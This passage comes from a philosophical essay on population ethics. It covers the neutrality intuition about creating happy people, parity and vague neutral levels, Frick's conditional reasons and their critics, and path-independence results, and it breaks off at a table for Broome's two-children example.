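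It also makes the intuition much easier to refute. The new definition is close to the constituency principle, and the six options with Ada, Ben and Cleo are just as much of a problem for it, because it implies that each option is better than the one before. So if "better than" is transitive, neutrality in the strong sense can't hold over any range of levels that includes Ada's, Ben's and Cleo's. The remaining question is whether the weak sense is worth keeping.

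Weak neutrality keeps only half of Narveson's slogan. Adding a happy child still doesn't make the world better, but neither does making existing people happier if enough new people come into existence as a side effect. Weak neutrality also can't justify economists' practice of leaving out descendants when they value road safety, since adding those descendants may cancel the good of the lives saved.

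The loss also matters for couples. The usual explanation of why they may stay childless for a small gain to themselves is that nothing weighs against that gain. Under weak neutrality, the world in which they stay childless need not be better than the one in which they have a child. They may still choose it if either of two incommensurate options is permissible, but the usual explanation no longer works, and it was a large part of what made the intuition attractive.

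Qizilbash, in *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality*, takes a position much like Rabinowicz's. He defends only the core of the intuition, that a neutral range exists, and not the further claim that neutral additions never offset anything. In earlier work he tentatively suggested that a neutral addition can never justify a significant sacrifice of other values, in which case neutrality might be greedy without being implausibly so. He now doubts whether it makes sense to extend his view to cases in which existing people gain or lose. Someone who doesn't extend it avoids the greediness objection, but has no account of choices in which having a child makes an existing person worse off.

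Frick also rejects the demand that neutrality not be greedy. He wants to resist the argument that we should ensure humanity's survival because more happy lives would make the world better, and for that he needs only the claim that adding worthwhile lives is often neutral. He bases this neutrality on the idea that wellbeing has value on condition that someone exists to have it. Broome notes that many people who feel neutral about adding lives also think human extinction would be very bad, and he takes this to suggest that their intuitions conflict. Frick proposes that humanity is valuable in itself and that sustaining it is a fitting response to that value. This gives a reason against extinction that doesn't depend on counting happy lives, so a person can consistently hold both views.

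### Parity and the charge of ad-hocness

Broome also complains that calling N and H incommensurate is a fudge. Sartre's student faced a clash between two values, his country and his mother. A couple choosing between N and H don't seem to face such a clash, because one option just contains more of whatever value people have. Broome asks why the options should then be incommensurate.

Rabinowicz answers with Ruth Chang's idea of parity. Two things are on a par if they are incommensurate but still comparable. On his account, one thing is better than another if we are required to prefer it, two things are equally good if we are required to be indifferent, and they are on a par if we may prefer either. In his model, each level in the neutral range gives a permissible ranking of worlds, calculated with the same subtraction and addition as Thornley's formula. Someone who uses a level below 2 will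 prefer C to A, and someone who uses a level above 2 will prefer A to C. Both preferences are permissible, so A and C are on a par. More cautious people may use a whole stretch of the range and have no preference between some worlds. In *The structure of critical sets*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga prove that their version of this theory is equivalent to his, and that under some plausible conditions the neutral levels must form an unbroken interval.

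The model is coherent, but it explains what incommensurateness is more than why it occurs. Broome can still ask why both preferences should be permissible. In a reply that Qizilbash quotes, he says that opposite preferences are fine in matters of taste but implausible in moral matters. Qizilbash suggests that public morality requires some preferences but may require none in this case. Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, sides with Broome on this point. He thinks incommensurable values can help with problems in population ethics, but denies that two populations are incommensurable merely because one contains more people.

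Qizilbash's own explanation starts with a comparison of restaurant meals. An excellent French meal is neither better nor worse than an excellent Italian one, and a slightly better French meal would still not be better than the Italian one. Perhaps only one value, pleasure, is at stake, but the meals differ too much in kind to be compared precisely. Similarly, comparing a world that contains a child with one that does not may be complex even if wellbeing is the only value involved.

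Qizilbash treats parity as a rough kind of equality, however, which causes a problem in the couple's case. If two meals are roughly equal, a large improvement in either makes it the better one. Likewise, if N and L are roughly equal, a large enough improvement in the child's life should make H better than N. But neutrality was supposed to hold over a wide range, with N no worse than H even when the child's life is much better in H than in L. Broome objects that most people think the neutral range is wide and that Qizilbash's version makes it narrow. Qizilbash replies that many different lives count as merely satisfactory, so the range may be wide in the ordinary sense. He also considers giving up the rule that any large improvement makes the improved option better than the other, which would allow a wider range. But that rule made parity a kind of equality, so without it the comparison with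 meals does less to explain why N and H are incommensurate.

### Vague boundaries

Broome's third objection concerns the edges of the neutral range. The upper edge is surely vague, since there is no exact level of happiness at which adding someone begins to improve the world. Suppose Cain's wellbeing would be near that edge. It is then indeterminate whether adding him makes the world better, but definite that it does not make the world worse. Broome holds that this is impossible, because if it is indeterminate whether x is better than y, it must also be indeterminate whether y is better than x. If he is right, the vagueness extends through the whole range, and no level of wellbeing is definitely neutral.

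Carlson (2004) disputes the principle behind this argument. In one of his counterexamples, which Rabinowicz recounts, two philosophers are equally excellent in every respect except that one has rhetorical skills the other lacks. It is indeterminate whether rhetorical skill adds to a philosopher's excellence, but it definitely does not detract from it. So it is indeterminate whether the skilled speaker is the better philosopher, but definite that the other is not. Cain's case is similar, since it is unclear whether a life like his improves a world but clear that it does not make one worse. This seems a good answer to Broome. Rabinowicz says that Broome recognised the strength of Carlson's criticism in a footnote to *Weighing Lives*.

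### A single neutral level

Broome replaces the neutral range with one neutral level, ν, at which adding a person leaves the world exactly as good as before. The value of a world is then

Σ (wᵢ − ν)

where the sum runs over everyone who ever exists. Anyone whose wellbeing is above ν makes the world better, and anyone below it makes the world worse. For the couple, where existing people fare equally well whatever happens, adding the child contributes 2 − ν in H and 1 − ν in L. The three options therefore rank as follows:

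| Neutral level ν | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | H | L | N |
| Between 1 and 2 | H | N | L |
| Above 2 | N | H | L |

N and L are equally good if ν is exactly 1, and N and H are equally good if ν is exactly 2. H is better than L whatever the value of ν.

Total utilitarians set ν at zero, the level of a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. They add up everyone's wellbeing and say that one ought to bring about the greatest total, so they rank H above L and L above N. On their view, the couple must have the child in H whenever they can, and must have her in L if the only alternative is N. Total utilitarians agree that L is wrong on the full menu, but they think N is wrong as well. They fully accept only one of the four usual verdicts, the one about H and L.

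A single level can have unwelcome consequences wherever it lies. At zero, it leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of wonderful lives some larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. A higher level leads to the sadistic conclusion, that adding miserable people can be better than adding a larger number of people with good lives. If ν is 2, for example, adding one person at −8 lowers the value of the world by 10, while adding eleven people at 1 lowers it by 11. Bykvist (2007) notes that lowering the neutral level makes the sadistic conclusion less troubling but the repugnant conclusion more so.

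Broome eases the dilemma by saying that the position of ν is vague, so it is indeterminate which level within a span is the neutral one. If the span reaches down to zero, the sadistic conclusion becomes neither definitely true nor definitely false. Rabinowicz thinks it is implausible that whether adding miserable lives is better than adding good ones could be indeterminate, but he admits that his own theory has a similar flaw, because it makes the two additions incommensurate.

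The vague level is greedy too. In the example with a hundred additional people, the world in which Adam and Eve keep their high wellbeing is worse if ν is 1 and better if ν is 3. If both are candidates for the neutral level, it is indeterminate which world is better, so adding the people has again swallowed up a huge loss. Broome accepts this but thinks it does his theory no harm, because he does not offer vagueness as an interpretation of neutrality. On his account, adding a person is generally either good or bad, even if nothing settles which, and we should expect something good or bad to be able to outweigh other things. Greediness would be a problem only if the addition were supposed to be neutral.

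That is a fair defence against the charge that neutral things should not offset losses, but it does not help with global warming. Broome called it absurd that warming might turn out not to be bad, yet Rabinowicz points out that Broome's own theory may make it indeterminate whether warming is bad. Broome partly admits this when he says that, once we give up neutrality, we have no right to assume that warming is bad just because it will kill millions, since its effects on population may be good enough to compensate. He also grants that choosing between options whose ranking is indeterminate is as hard in practice as choosing between incommensurate ones. Qizilbash (2007), in *The parity view and intuitions of neutrality*, argues that parity may fit Broome's intuitions at least as well as vagueness does.

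The two theories do differ about the couple. If N and H are incommensurate, neither is better, which supports the common view that either is permissible. If ν is vague, it is indeterminate whether H is better, so someone who thinks the couple must do what is best cannot tell them that staying childless is permissible. Rabinowicz adds that a single neutral level implies a single correct ranking of worlds, even if nobody can say exactly what it is. He finds this dogmatic because reasonable people may differ over how good a life must be before they favour adding it.

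In *Getting Personal*, Rabinowicz (2022) returns to a different kind of neutral range, which he had suggested in 2009. Many levels of wellbeing might be neither better nor worse for a person than never existing, and adding someone might be neutral at exactly those levels. This would close the gap between what is good for a person and what is good for the world. It would also avoid the sadistic conclusion, because any life worth living would make the world better and any life worth not living would make it worse. But it would give up neutrality about good lives. The child's life is worth living in both L and H, so both would be better than N.

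### Neutrality as a claim about conduct

Broome rejects neutrality as a claim about goodness, but allows that it may be true as a claim about what we ought to do. Even if the world would be better if a couple had a child, they might have no moral responsibility to have one. Similarly, he suggests that we may be entitled to ignore global warming's effect on population when we decide public policy, even if that effect is very good or very bad.

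This concession would restore the common verdict on N and H. The couple could choose either, whether H is better or worse than N. But the concession needs a limit, because they must not ignore the child's wellbeing when they choose between H and L. Broome does not say why her wellbeing should count in that choice but not in the decision whether to have her.

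## Conditional reasons and what they say about the three options

The couple need a reason to choose H over L that is not also a reason to choose H over N. An obvious suggestion is that the child's wellbeing counts only if she exists. Broome proposed a version of this idea in 1988 as a claim about goodness. In his half of Broome and Morton, he explains why he gave it up.

### A smooth sea and a warm autumn

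Suppose someone wants the sea to be smooth next week if she crosses the Channel. She prefers a smooth crossing to a rough one, and if she stays at home she doesn't care what the sea is like. Broome points out that her want bears on whether she should cross, though it may seem not to. She prefers one crossing to the other, so staying at home cannot rank equally with both. If she is indifferent between staying at home and a rough crossing, she must prefer a smooth crossing to staying at home. Her want therefore gives her a reason to cross if the sea will be smooth, or else a reason not to cross if it will be rough.

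Staying at home corresponds to N, the smooth crossing to H and the rough one to L. An ordinary conditional preference therefore doesn't help the couple, who need one that leaves them indifferent about whether the condition is met. Broome finds this stronger kind in "The Makropulos Case", Bernard Williams's paper on what reason people have to go on living. Williams thinks some wants give a person a reason to stay alive, while others are conditional on being alive. Someone might want a warm autumn if she lives to see it, without this giving her any reason to live until autumn. Broome thinks we can even make sense of a person who doesn't mind whether she lives or dies, but wants to be healthy if she lives.

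Broome extends the idea from wants to goods. A good is conditional on someone's existence, in this strong sense, if it is better that she has it given that she exists, but it does nothing to make her existence better than her non-existence. The Epicureans thought of pleasure in a similar way, as good to have while alive but no reason to stay alive, and concluded that death does no harm. Broome speculates that the only goods that give people a reason to stay alive come from continuing tasks they have already begun, such as a career or bringing up children. Even these goods depend on having lived long enough to begin the task, so every good in a life would be conditional on the person's existing, and there would be no value in creating her. He puts no weight on this argument, but it shows how someone could value all the goods in a life without valuing its creation.

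In the couple's case, the child's wellbeing would make H better than L, while leaving both exactly as good as N. This is the same contradiction as in the constituency argument. Broome says that adding the word "conditionally" does not remove it, so he considers the idea incoherent as a claim about betterness. He admits that the idea still guides action sensibly among these three options, but he abandons it because it makes "better than" cyclic in some cases where an existing child also gains or loses.

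### Changing how wellbeing matters

Broome objects to a ranking of outcomes, so his objection need not apply to a claim about reasons for action. Frick develops a theory of such reasons in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014) and also defends it in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020).

Many alternatives to total utilitarianism restrict whose wellbeing counts. Frick thinks this approach is mistaken, and three of the views he rejects do give wrong answers about the couple's options. Presentism counts only people who already exist, so before the child's conception it gives the couple no reason to choose H over L. Asymmetrical necessitarianism, which Ben Bradley discusses without endorsing, counts everyone's suffering but counts happiness only for people who will exist whatever the agent does. If the only options are H and L, the child will exist either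 way, so the couple must choose H. But if they can also choose N, her happiness no longer counts, and the view wrongly permits L.

The third view, actualism, counts everyone who ever lives, given what the agent actually does. If the couple choose L, the child is an actual person who would have been better off in H, so L is wrong. If they choose N, she never exists, and nothing counts against L. Whether L is wrong depends on whether they choose it, so they cannot use actualism to decide beforehand whether to rule it out.

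Frick changes how wellbeing matters instead. On what he calls a teleological view, the right response to anything valuable is to promote it, and one can promote happiness either by making existing people happier or by creating more happy people. Frick thinks this reverses the true order of explanation, because wellbeing matters only because people do. His argument, applied to the child, runs as follows:

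1. It matters whether she is happy only because she matters.
2. She matters because she has moral status, which depends on what she is like, such as whether things can go well or badly for her and whether she can choose her own ends.
3. She has such features only in outcomes in which she exists.
4. So the fact that she is not happy is of moral concern only in outcomes in which she exists.
5. She does not exist in N, so the absence of her happiness from N is of no moral concern. If the couple had a moral reason to create her for the sake of that happiness, their failure to act on it would be of moral concern. So they have no such reason.

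The couple must also have a reason not to create a miserable child. To explain this, Frick uses a standard that applies only in certain outcomes. The standard of the child's wellbeing applies wherever she exists, and her life meets it if it is worth living. There is a reason to avoid an outcome that fails the standard, but no reason to choose an outcome that meets it over one where it doesn't apply. For example, anyone who climbs Mount Everest needs a working oxygen mask. Not having one is a reason not to climb, but having one is no reason to climb. Promises seem to work the same way, since we should not make promises we can't keep, but being able to keep a promise is no reason to make it.

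### The form of the reason

Frick's Threshold Requirement states the reason as a conditional, and it matters which part of the conditional the word "reason" governs:

- Narrow scope: if the couple create a child, they have a reason to give her a life worth living.
- Wide scope: the couple have a reason to make it true that, if they create a child, her life is worth living.

Frick chooses the wide-scope form. On the narrow reading, the couple would acquire the reason only by creating the child, so it could not count against creating her. If she had an incurable disease that made her life miserable whatever anyone did, the narrow reading would also give them a reason to do something impossible, and some philosophers think nobody can have such a reason. On the wide reading, they can comply with the reason by not creating her.

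Getting from this conditional reason to a plain reason not to have the child takes a further step, and such steps are not generally valid. It is necessarily true that if there is water in a glass, there is something in the glass. It does not follow that a glass with water in it necessarily has something in it, because the glass could have been empty. Frick therefore follows Patricia Greenspan in adopting two limited rules. Let R mean "the couple have a reason to make it true that", and let U mean "the couple can no longer change the fact that". Let C stand for their creating the child and W for their giving her a life worth living.

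- Rule 1: from R(if C, then W) and U(C), infer R(W).
- Rule 2: from R(if C, then W) and U(not W), infer R(not C).

Rule 1 gives the couple a reason to give the child a life worth living once they have created her. Rule 2 gives them a reason not to create her if they could not give her such a life. Neither rule gives them a reason to create a child because her life would be good. The rules apply only when the couple can no longer change the relevant fact. Without this condition, having an evil aim could give someone a reason to take the necessary means, even though a person who can still choose whether to take the means can also still give up the aim.

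The Threshold Requirement does not distinguish L from H, because both lives are worth living. Frick adds that an outcome can meet a standard to a greater or lesser degree. A climber might have a choice between the sort of mask available to Edmund Hillary in 1953 and a modern one. If the old mask were the only one, it would give her no reason to stay at home. If both are available, she has a reason to take the modern one, but even that mask gives her no reason to climb. Staying at home corresponds to the couple's option N, the modern mask to H and the old one to L.

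The Maximization Requirement applies this to children. If someone is going to create a person, and could give that person either of two lives worth living, they have a reason to choose the life with higher wellbeing over the other. Frick calls this a contrastive reason. It favours one option over another without favouring it over every alternative, so it is not a reason to choose H over N.

The requirement applies only when the same child would exist in both outcomes. For non-identity cases, Frick adds the Selection Requirement, under which someone who could create either of two different people has a contrastive reason, if they create anyone, to create the one who would have higher wellbeing. This follows from a more general principle that, when standards of the same kind belong to different individuals, there is a reason, all else being equal, to choose the outcome that meets its standard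 to the higher degree. The reasons given by the two requirements need not be equally strong. Frick suggests that a parent who chooses the worse life for the same child may wrong that child, while a parent who chooses the less happy of two children may wrong nobody.

### Deriving the verdicts

Since the couple's choice affects nobody but the child, Frick's principles give these results:

| Options open | Principle that decides | Permissible |
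|---|---|---|
| N or L | L meets the Threshold Requirement, and a good life is no reason to create someone | Either |
| N or H | H meets the Threshold Requirement, and a good life is no reason to create someone | Either |
| H or L | Maximization Requirement | H |
| N, H or L | Maximization Requirement against L, and no reason for or against N | N or H |

If the child in H would be a different person from the child in L, the Selection Requirement applies instead of the Maximization Requirement, and the verdicts stay the same.

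The derivation also needs a link between reasons and permissibility, because Frick's requirements give only reasons, which other considerations may outweigh. The natural link is that an option is wrong if there is an undefeated moral reason to choose another available option instead. L is then wrong whenever H is available, whether or not N is too. With this link, the theory satisfies the same consistency conditions as the verdicts.

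The contrastive form of the Maximization Requirement matters for the first row, where N and L are the only options. Suppose we replaced the requirement with a wide-scope reason to make it true that, if the couple create a child, her wellbeing is 2. The couple cannot give her 2 in this case, so Rule 2 would give them a reason not to create her, and L would be wrong even against N. Frick avoids this because his requirement compares L only with a better life that is available.

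Frick's reason also differs from an ordinary reason to help people. Suppose someone could give one existing person a moderate benefit or another a large one, without sacrificing anything. They would have a stronger reason to give the large benefit, but they would also have a reason to give either one rather than nothing, so doing nothing would be wrong. When giving the benefit means creating someone, Frick accepts that there is a stronger reason to give the large benefit than the moderate one, but denies that either benefit is a reason to create someone rather than no one. His critics mostly question whether he has justified that denial.

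### Whether the theory assumes the asymmetry

Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, think Frick's account is more plausible than earlier ones but deny that the wide-scope principle helps explain the asymmetry. They think Frick can explain it only by appealing to a further asymmetry, which he leaves unexplained and which in effect reaffirms the original.

There does seem to be a logical difficulty with Frick's conditional reason. "If the couple create a child, her life is worth living" is false only if they create a child whose life is not worth living, so a reason to make this sentence true is just a reason to avoid that outcome. N and a happy child both make it true, so this reason does not favor the happy child over N. Aaron (2022), in *The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized*, constructs a mirror image, which is a reason to make the sentence "If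 the couple create a child, they do not make her happy" false. The only way to do that is to create a happy child, so this would be a reason to have one. Someone could accept both reasons and have a symmetrical view, and nothing in the logic of conditionals supports accepting only Frick's.

Frick partly anticipates this. He says that his notion of a standard is itself asymmetrical, and that relying on it would beg the question unless he first argued that a good life is no reason to create someone. His five-step argument about who matters is meant to show this. He could use the same argument to reject Aaron's mirror image, because a couple who chose N would fail to comply with Aaron's reason even though their choice leaves nobody whose lack of happiness is a moral concern. This answers the charge of simple circularity, but it makes the rules and the wide-scope requirement much less important,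 because they state precisely a conclusion that the five steps have to establish first.

This dispute does not affect the verdict that L is wrong, because that verdict comes from the Maximization Requirement and does not depend on Rules 1 and 2. Even if the couple had a reason to create a happy child, they would have a stronger reason to choose H than L. But Frick's explanation of why they may choose N would then fail.

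Aaron also notes a smaller gap in the treatment of bad lives. Rule 2 applies only if the couple cannot give the child a life worth living. Suppose they could, but will predictably neglect her. They already seem to have a reason not to have her, but Rule 2 does not give them one because they could still prevent her misery. Frick can reply that creating her and then neglecting her would violate the wide-scope reason itself. A rule about what people will foreseeably do would give the couple a reason not to have her, but it would also raise the awkward question of whether parents can excuse themselves from a good option by predicting their own bad behaviour.

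### Acting for the child's sake

Another objection to the five-step argument is that it treats two questions as one. The first is whether people matter as individuals or merely as containers for a total amount of wellbeing. The second is whether a person's good can be a reason to create her. Someone might want a child to exist because the child's life would be good for her, and also want a second possible child to exist for the second child's own sake. This person thinks there is a reason to create each child, without treating either as a container or as replaceable by the other.

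Frick acknowledges that such views exist. Parfit discussed one, the Wide Total Principle, which says we should create happy people because doing so benefits them, not because the world needs more happiness. So even if it is fair to complain that total utilitarians treat people as interchangeable, this does not show that a good life is no reason to create someone. Frick's case against the Wide Total Principle has to rest on the claim that in N there is nobody whose missing happiness could matter.

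But a similar claim seems to apply to misery. If the couple choose N to avoid creating a miserable child, nobody in N is better off because of their choice. Frick's reply, as Aaron reports it, is that they can still avoid creating her for her own sake, because she exists in the outcome they are avoiding and that outcome would be bad for her. McMahan suggested to Aaron in correspondence that the same reasoning works for a happy child, who exists in the outcome the couple could bring about and for whom it would be good. If people could act for someone's sake only when that person already exists, the couple could not avoid creating a miserable child for her sake either.

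The best reply is probably that these reasons concern complaints. A miserable child could complain that her parents created her, but a child who never exists cannot complain. The child in L can also complain, because her parents could have given her the life in H. Aaron (2023), in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, describes such theories as holding that there is a moral reason to avoid complaints but none to promote gratefulness. This would explain why Frick looks for something to regret in each outcome rather than something to be glad about. The view is coherent, but it doesn't follow from the claim that people matter. Someone who thinks that caring about people includes wanting them to flourish, not just to have no complaint, need not accept it.

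If the reply fails, the couple may have some reason to choose H over N, and to choose L over N when H is unavailable. Whether N would then be wrong depends on how strong that reason is and whether people are permitted to reject a better option when the choice doesn't affect their own interests. L would still be wrong when H is available.

### The support from other values

Frick tries to make the asymmetry less surprising by pointing to similar asymmetries in other values. He says it would be absurd to create people only so that they could treat one another justly, although people who already exist have good reason to treat one another that way. He says much the same about liberty, honesty, loyalty and health. If these values don't give us reason to create new people, perhaps wellbeing doesn't either.

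Aaron replies that most of these cases lack the feature that makes the original asymmetry puzzling. A happy life is good for the person who lives it, but meeting the other standards often does no good. A teacher has a reason not to set an extra exam that would be unfair, but no reason to set one merely because it would be fair, since an unnecessary fair exam does nobody any good. People who think we should promote whatever is good can therefore accept the asymmetries about exams and promises without accepting the one about lives. Aaron adds that one may have a reason to create a desire and satisfy it when this does some good. If learning an instrument would be good for a child who would otherwise do something of no value, there is a reason to give her the desire to play.

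Aaron argues that justice helps Frick only on certain views of what justice is, although it may seem a better example because many people think a just society is valuable. If justice matters only because it makes lives go better, the claim that we need not create just people is an instance of the claim about happy people, and cannot support it. If injustice is bad but justice is neutral, the case is like the unfair exam. Others think that justice governs those who already take part in a shared practice, as John Rawls's principles do. On that view, even an existing person has no reason of justice to join the practice. But there is clearly a reason to make an existing person happier, so justice does not show the same difference between helping existing people and creating new ones.

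A defender could say that a happy life is good for the child but does not make the world better, which would make it like the fair exam after all. Frick has defended a claim of this kind. Aaron replies that this moves the puzzle from reasons to value, because we can now ask why a miserable life makes the world worse if a happy one does not make it better. The analogies may still help Frick modestly, by showing that asymmetrical reasons are common and not peculiar to childbirth. But they do not show that reasons concerning wellbeing have this form, so they give N little independent support. The verdict about H and L does not depend on the analogies when the child is the same person in both.

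### Comparing two different children

The Selection Requirement is more open to challenge. If the same child exists in H and L, the fact that the better life is better for her is reason enough to choose it, whatever one thinks about standards. But if the children are different, Frick needs the general principle that it is better to meet one person's standard to a high degree than another's to a lower degree.

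According to Aaron, Frick supports this principle with an example about pay. An employer can spend the same money on either of two workers, but high taxes would leave one with a much smaller but still adequate wage. It seems that the employer should prefer the worker who would receive more, even though an adequate wage is no reason to hire anyone. Frick stipulates that the hiring does the same amount of good either way, so the intuition cannot simply be about doing more good.

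Aaron thinks the intuition disappears once we take that stipulation seriously. In his version, an employer needs a graphic designer for one job. One candidate would receive $4,000 after tax and the other $5,000, and both amounts are clearly adequate. Each would use the money to buy the same computer, which costs $2,000 in the first designer's country and $3,000 in the second's because of an import tax. The higher wage does no extra good, and the people Aaron has asked say it doesn't matter whom the employer hires. If the second designer's pay is still more adequate, this is a counterexample to Frick's principle.

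Frick could deny that it is. Pay is presumably more adequate when it can do more for the worker, and each designer has $2,000 left after buying the computer, so their claims are equally well satisfied. But if pay is more adequate only when it leaves the worker better off, Frick's original example no longer provides separate evidence for his principle, because people who simply want to do the most good will also agree that one should hire the worker who would benefit more. Aaron says similar criticisms apply to Frick's other examples, such as keeping promises to different degrees. Aaron's objection therefore threatens the verdict that L is wrong, but only when the child in L would be a different person from the child in H.

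The principle must also measure different people's lives on the same scale. Suppose the couple could create one of two children. The first would have a condition that limits how well her life could go, but her life would be the best possible for her. The second would have a much better life, though not the best possible for him. If meeting a standard meant coming close to one's own limit, the couple would have to create the first child. Frick avoids this because he measures wellbeing in absolute terms and puts no upper limit on the standard. On his view, if someone exists, we have reason to want the best for her on this absolute scale. If her life is mediocre, we have reason to regret this for her sake, even if it could not have gone better. Creating the happier child therefore brings the world closer to what we have reason to want.

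This explains why the couple should prefer one child to another, but it makes N harder to accommodate. If every life could in principle go better, we would have something to regret about any child we created, but not if we chose N. A couple who wanted only to avoid such regret would therefore choose N over H. Frick can answer that the reason is contrastive, so it applies when we compare one child with another but not when we compare either child with N. He can add that only a life below the threshold gives a reason against creating it. This restores the four verdicts, though a critic may reasonably ask why falling short of a better life should count when we compare two children but not when we ask whether to create either.

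Aaron's 2023 theory explains why the happier child is preferable without appealing to conditional reasons. He proposes that we have no moral reason to promote what is good for people, but that we do have a moral reason to prevent what is bad for them, including unfulfilled potential. He measures potential by what is possible for members of a kind, such as human beings, rather than for the particular individual. A person who dies at thirty after a happy life has therefore missed more than a person who dies at seventy after a much happier one, even if the first could never have lived longer. So there is a reason to create the second person instead of the first, although the first would have no complaint about having been created. The theory also favours H over L when the child is the same in both.

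On this theory, as on Frick's, L is worse than H because of something that someone who exists would lack. The same question about N is harder for this theory, because even a very good life may leave some potential unfulfilled. If that misfortune counts against creating the child, and nothing good in her life counts in favour, the couple have a reason to choose N over H. The theory's defender has to let the good in a life offset the bad without treating that good as a reason to create the life, as in McMahan's dispute with Belshaw.

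## When existing people gain or lose by the choice

Frick's principles gave the four usual verdicts when a couple's choice affects only the child, but Broome's greediness objection is about choices that also affect somebody else, such as Eve. Applying conditional reasons to those choices requires two assumptions about how to weigh a possible child's wellbeing against other people's. The first is that gains and losses to existing people give the same reasons as they do when nobody's existence is at stake. The second is that when two options contain the same number of people, there is more reason to choose the one with higher total wellbeing. Neither assumption makes a good life a reason to create the person who would live it.

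In what follows, one option beats another if there is an undefeated moral reason to choose it when those two are the only options.

### Eve's loss

Rabinowicz's options give Adam, Eve and Cain these levels of wellbeing, in that order: A is (3, 4, absent), B is (3, 4, 1) and C is (3, 3, 3). Suppose that someone other than Eve is choosing, so that her loss is not just a sacrifice she decides to make. The pairs then compare as follows:

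- A beats C. Eve has 4 in A and 3 in C, which is a reason to choose A. Cain's good life is no reason to choose C, so nothing opposes it.
- C beats B. Both contain the same three people, and the total is 9 in C and 8 in B.
- Neither A nor B beats the other. Adam and Eve fare the same in both, and Cain's life in B is worth living.

So with conditional reasons, Eve's loss still decides between A and C, and the view is not greedy. The loss would decide even if a hundred people came into existence in C, because a hundred good lives give no more reason to create anyone than one does. If neutrality instead means incommensurateness, adding Cain cancels the loss and leaves A and C incommensurate.

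The earlier proof that A is not better than C relied on transitivity, because if A were better than C, it would also be better than B. "Better than" may be transitive because of what it means, but "beats" concerns what there is reason to do when only two options are available, and its meaning does not guarantee that A beats B. The difficulty comes when all three options are available.

### Wrong because of an option that is also wrong

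The couple's verdicts followed from the rule that an option is wrong if any available option beats it. When A, B and C are all available, C is wrong because A beats it, and B is wrong because C beats it, so only A is permissible. Yet B is permissible when A is the only alternative. Adding C makes B wrong, even though C is itself wrong. Someone who chose B might protest that she can hardly be at fault for not choosing an option that was itself wrong.

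A fair answer to the chooser is that she could have chosen A and wronged neither Cain nor Eve. In B, Cain can complain that he has 1 when he could have had 3. In C, Eve can complain that she has 3 when she could have had 4. In A, nobody has a complaint, because Eve has as much as she could have had and Cain does not exist. C matters because it shows what the chooser owed Cain if she was going to create him.

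The alternative is to let only permissible options make other options wrong. Nothing beats A, so A is permissible and makes C wrong. C then cannot make B wrong, so B is permissible too, as it was against A alone. But B is wrong when B and C are the only options, so removing A turns a permissible option into a wrong one, which violates alpha. The result is also hard to justify morally, because the option of creating nobody would excuse treating a child worse. Someone who has to create Cain must give him 3 at Eve's expense, while someone who could have created nobody may give him 1.

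Stewart, in *Path Independence and a Persistent Paradox of Population Ethics*, proves that any way of choosing from such a menu has a cost. Path independence, the requirement that the order in which we consider the options makes no difference, is equivalent to alpha together with a condition called Aizerman's axiom. According to the axiom, if a smaller menu still contains everything that was permissible on a larger one, nothing that was wrong on the larger menu becomes permissible on the smaller. Applied to A, B and C, his proof runs as follows:

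1. At least one of the three is permissible on the full menu.
2. It is not B, because alpha would then make B permissible against C alone, and it isn't.
3. Suppose it is not C either, so that only A is permissible. The menu of A and B still contains A, so by Aizerman's axiom B is wrong on that menu too. But B is permissible against A alone.
4. So C is permissible on the full menu, and by alpha it is permissible against A alone.

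In Stewart's version, A is a population of blissful lives and C is a much larger population of lives barely worth living, so step 4 is a form of the repugnant conclusion. In Eve's case, step 4 is a form of greediness, because one may choose C over A despite her loss. Anyone who accepts the verdicts on A versus B and B versus C must therefore either accept greediness or give up path independence.

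Critical-range views satisfy path independence. Stewart notes that choices are path independent exactly when there is a set of rankings such that the permissible options are exactly those that come top on at least one of them. Choices have this form if each level in the neutral range gives a ranking and people may act on any of these rankings. A and C each come top on some of the rankings and B comes top on none, so A and C are both permissible and the view is greedy.

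Someone who relies on conditional reasons gives up path independence instead. If she considers A and C first, she rejects C, and when B comes up she finds that A and B are both permissible. If she considers all three together, only A is permissible. Stewart thinks the order of consideration is ethically arbitrary, and points out that whoever controls it could manipulate her. Giving up path independence still seems acceptable, because she can protect herself by looking at all the options before rejecting any. She also has reason to remember C after rejecting it, because it shows how much better off Cain could have been.

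Cato (2024), in *Acyclic population ethics and menu-dependent relations*, shows that weaker conditions lead to the same conclusion. Under one of them, property δ, if two options are both permissible on some menu, adding more options never makes one of them the only permissible choice. The rule that leaves only A violates δ, because A and B are both permissible until C is added. Objecting that path independence is too demanding on very long menus, as Cato thinks it may be, is therefore not enough to avoid the conclusion. But a person who believes that C reveals a wrong done to Cain in B has the same reason to reject δ.

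### A duty to have a child

A companion case from Rabinowicz, in which Eve gains, causes more trouble. Call the options X, Y and Z:

| Option | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | – |
| Y | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Z | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Z beats X, because Eve gains and nothing counts against her gain. Y beats Z, because the same people exist in both and the total is 7 in Y and 6 in Z. Neither X nor Y beats the other. If an option is wrong whenever another available option beats it, X and Z are both wrong, and the chooser must choose Y. She must therefore create Cain, even though Adam and Eve are no better off in Y than in X and Cain's good life is no reason to create him. If Z were not available, she could choose X.

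This verdict is much worse than the one on B. Nobody acquires a duty to create a happy child just because another arrangement, itself wrong, would have benefited Eve at the child's expense. The problem doesn't depend on the rule, because X is wrong when Z is the only alternative, and Z is wrong when Y is the only alternative. By alpha, then, neither X nor Z can be permissible on the full menu, which leaves only Y. A defender of conditional reasons who wants X to stay permissible has to give up alpha.

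The rule that only permissible options can make other options wrong works well in this case. Y is permissible and makes Z wrong, so Z cannot make X wrong, and the chooser may pick X or Y. But the rule fails completely in a third case.

### Broome's two children

The menu of A, B and C avoids a cycle only because Eve's wellbeing is exactly the same in A and B. If she had 4.1 in B, then B would beat A, C would still beat B (by a total of 9 to 8.1), and A would still beat C. Example 2 in Broome's half of Broome and Morton has this structure. Parents with one child can have a second, and can then divide their resources equally or unequally between the two. Everyone else fares the same whatever the parents do.

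| Option | First child | Second child |
|---|---|---|
| 2A | 5 | – |
| 2B | 6 | 1 |
| 2C | 4 | 4 |

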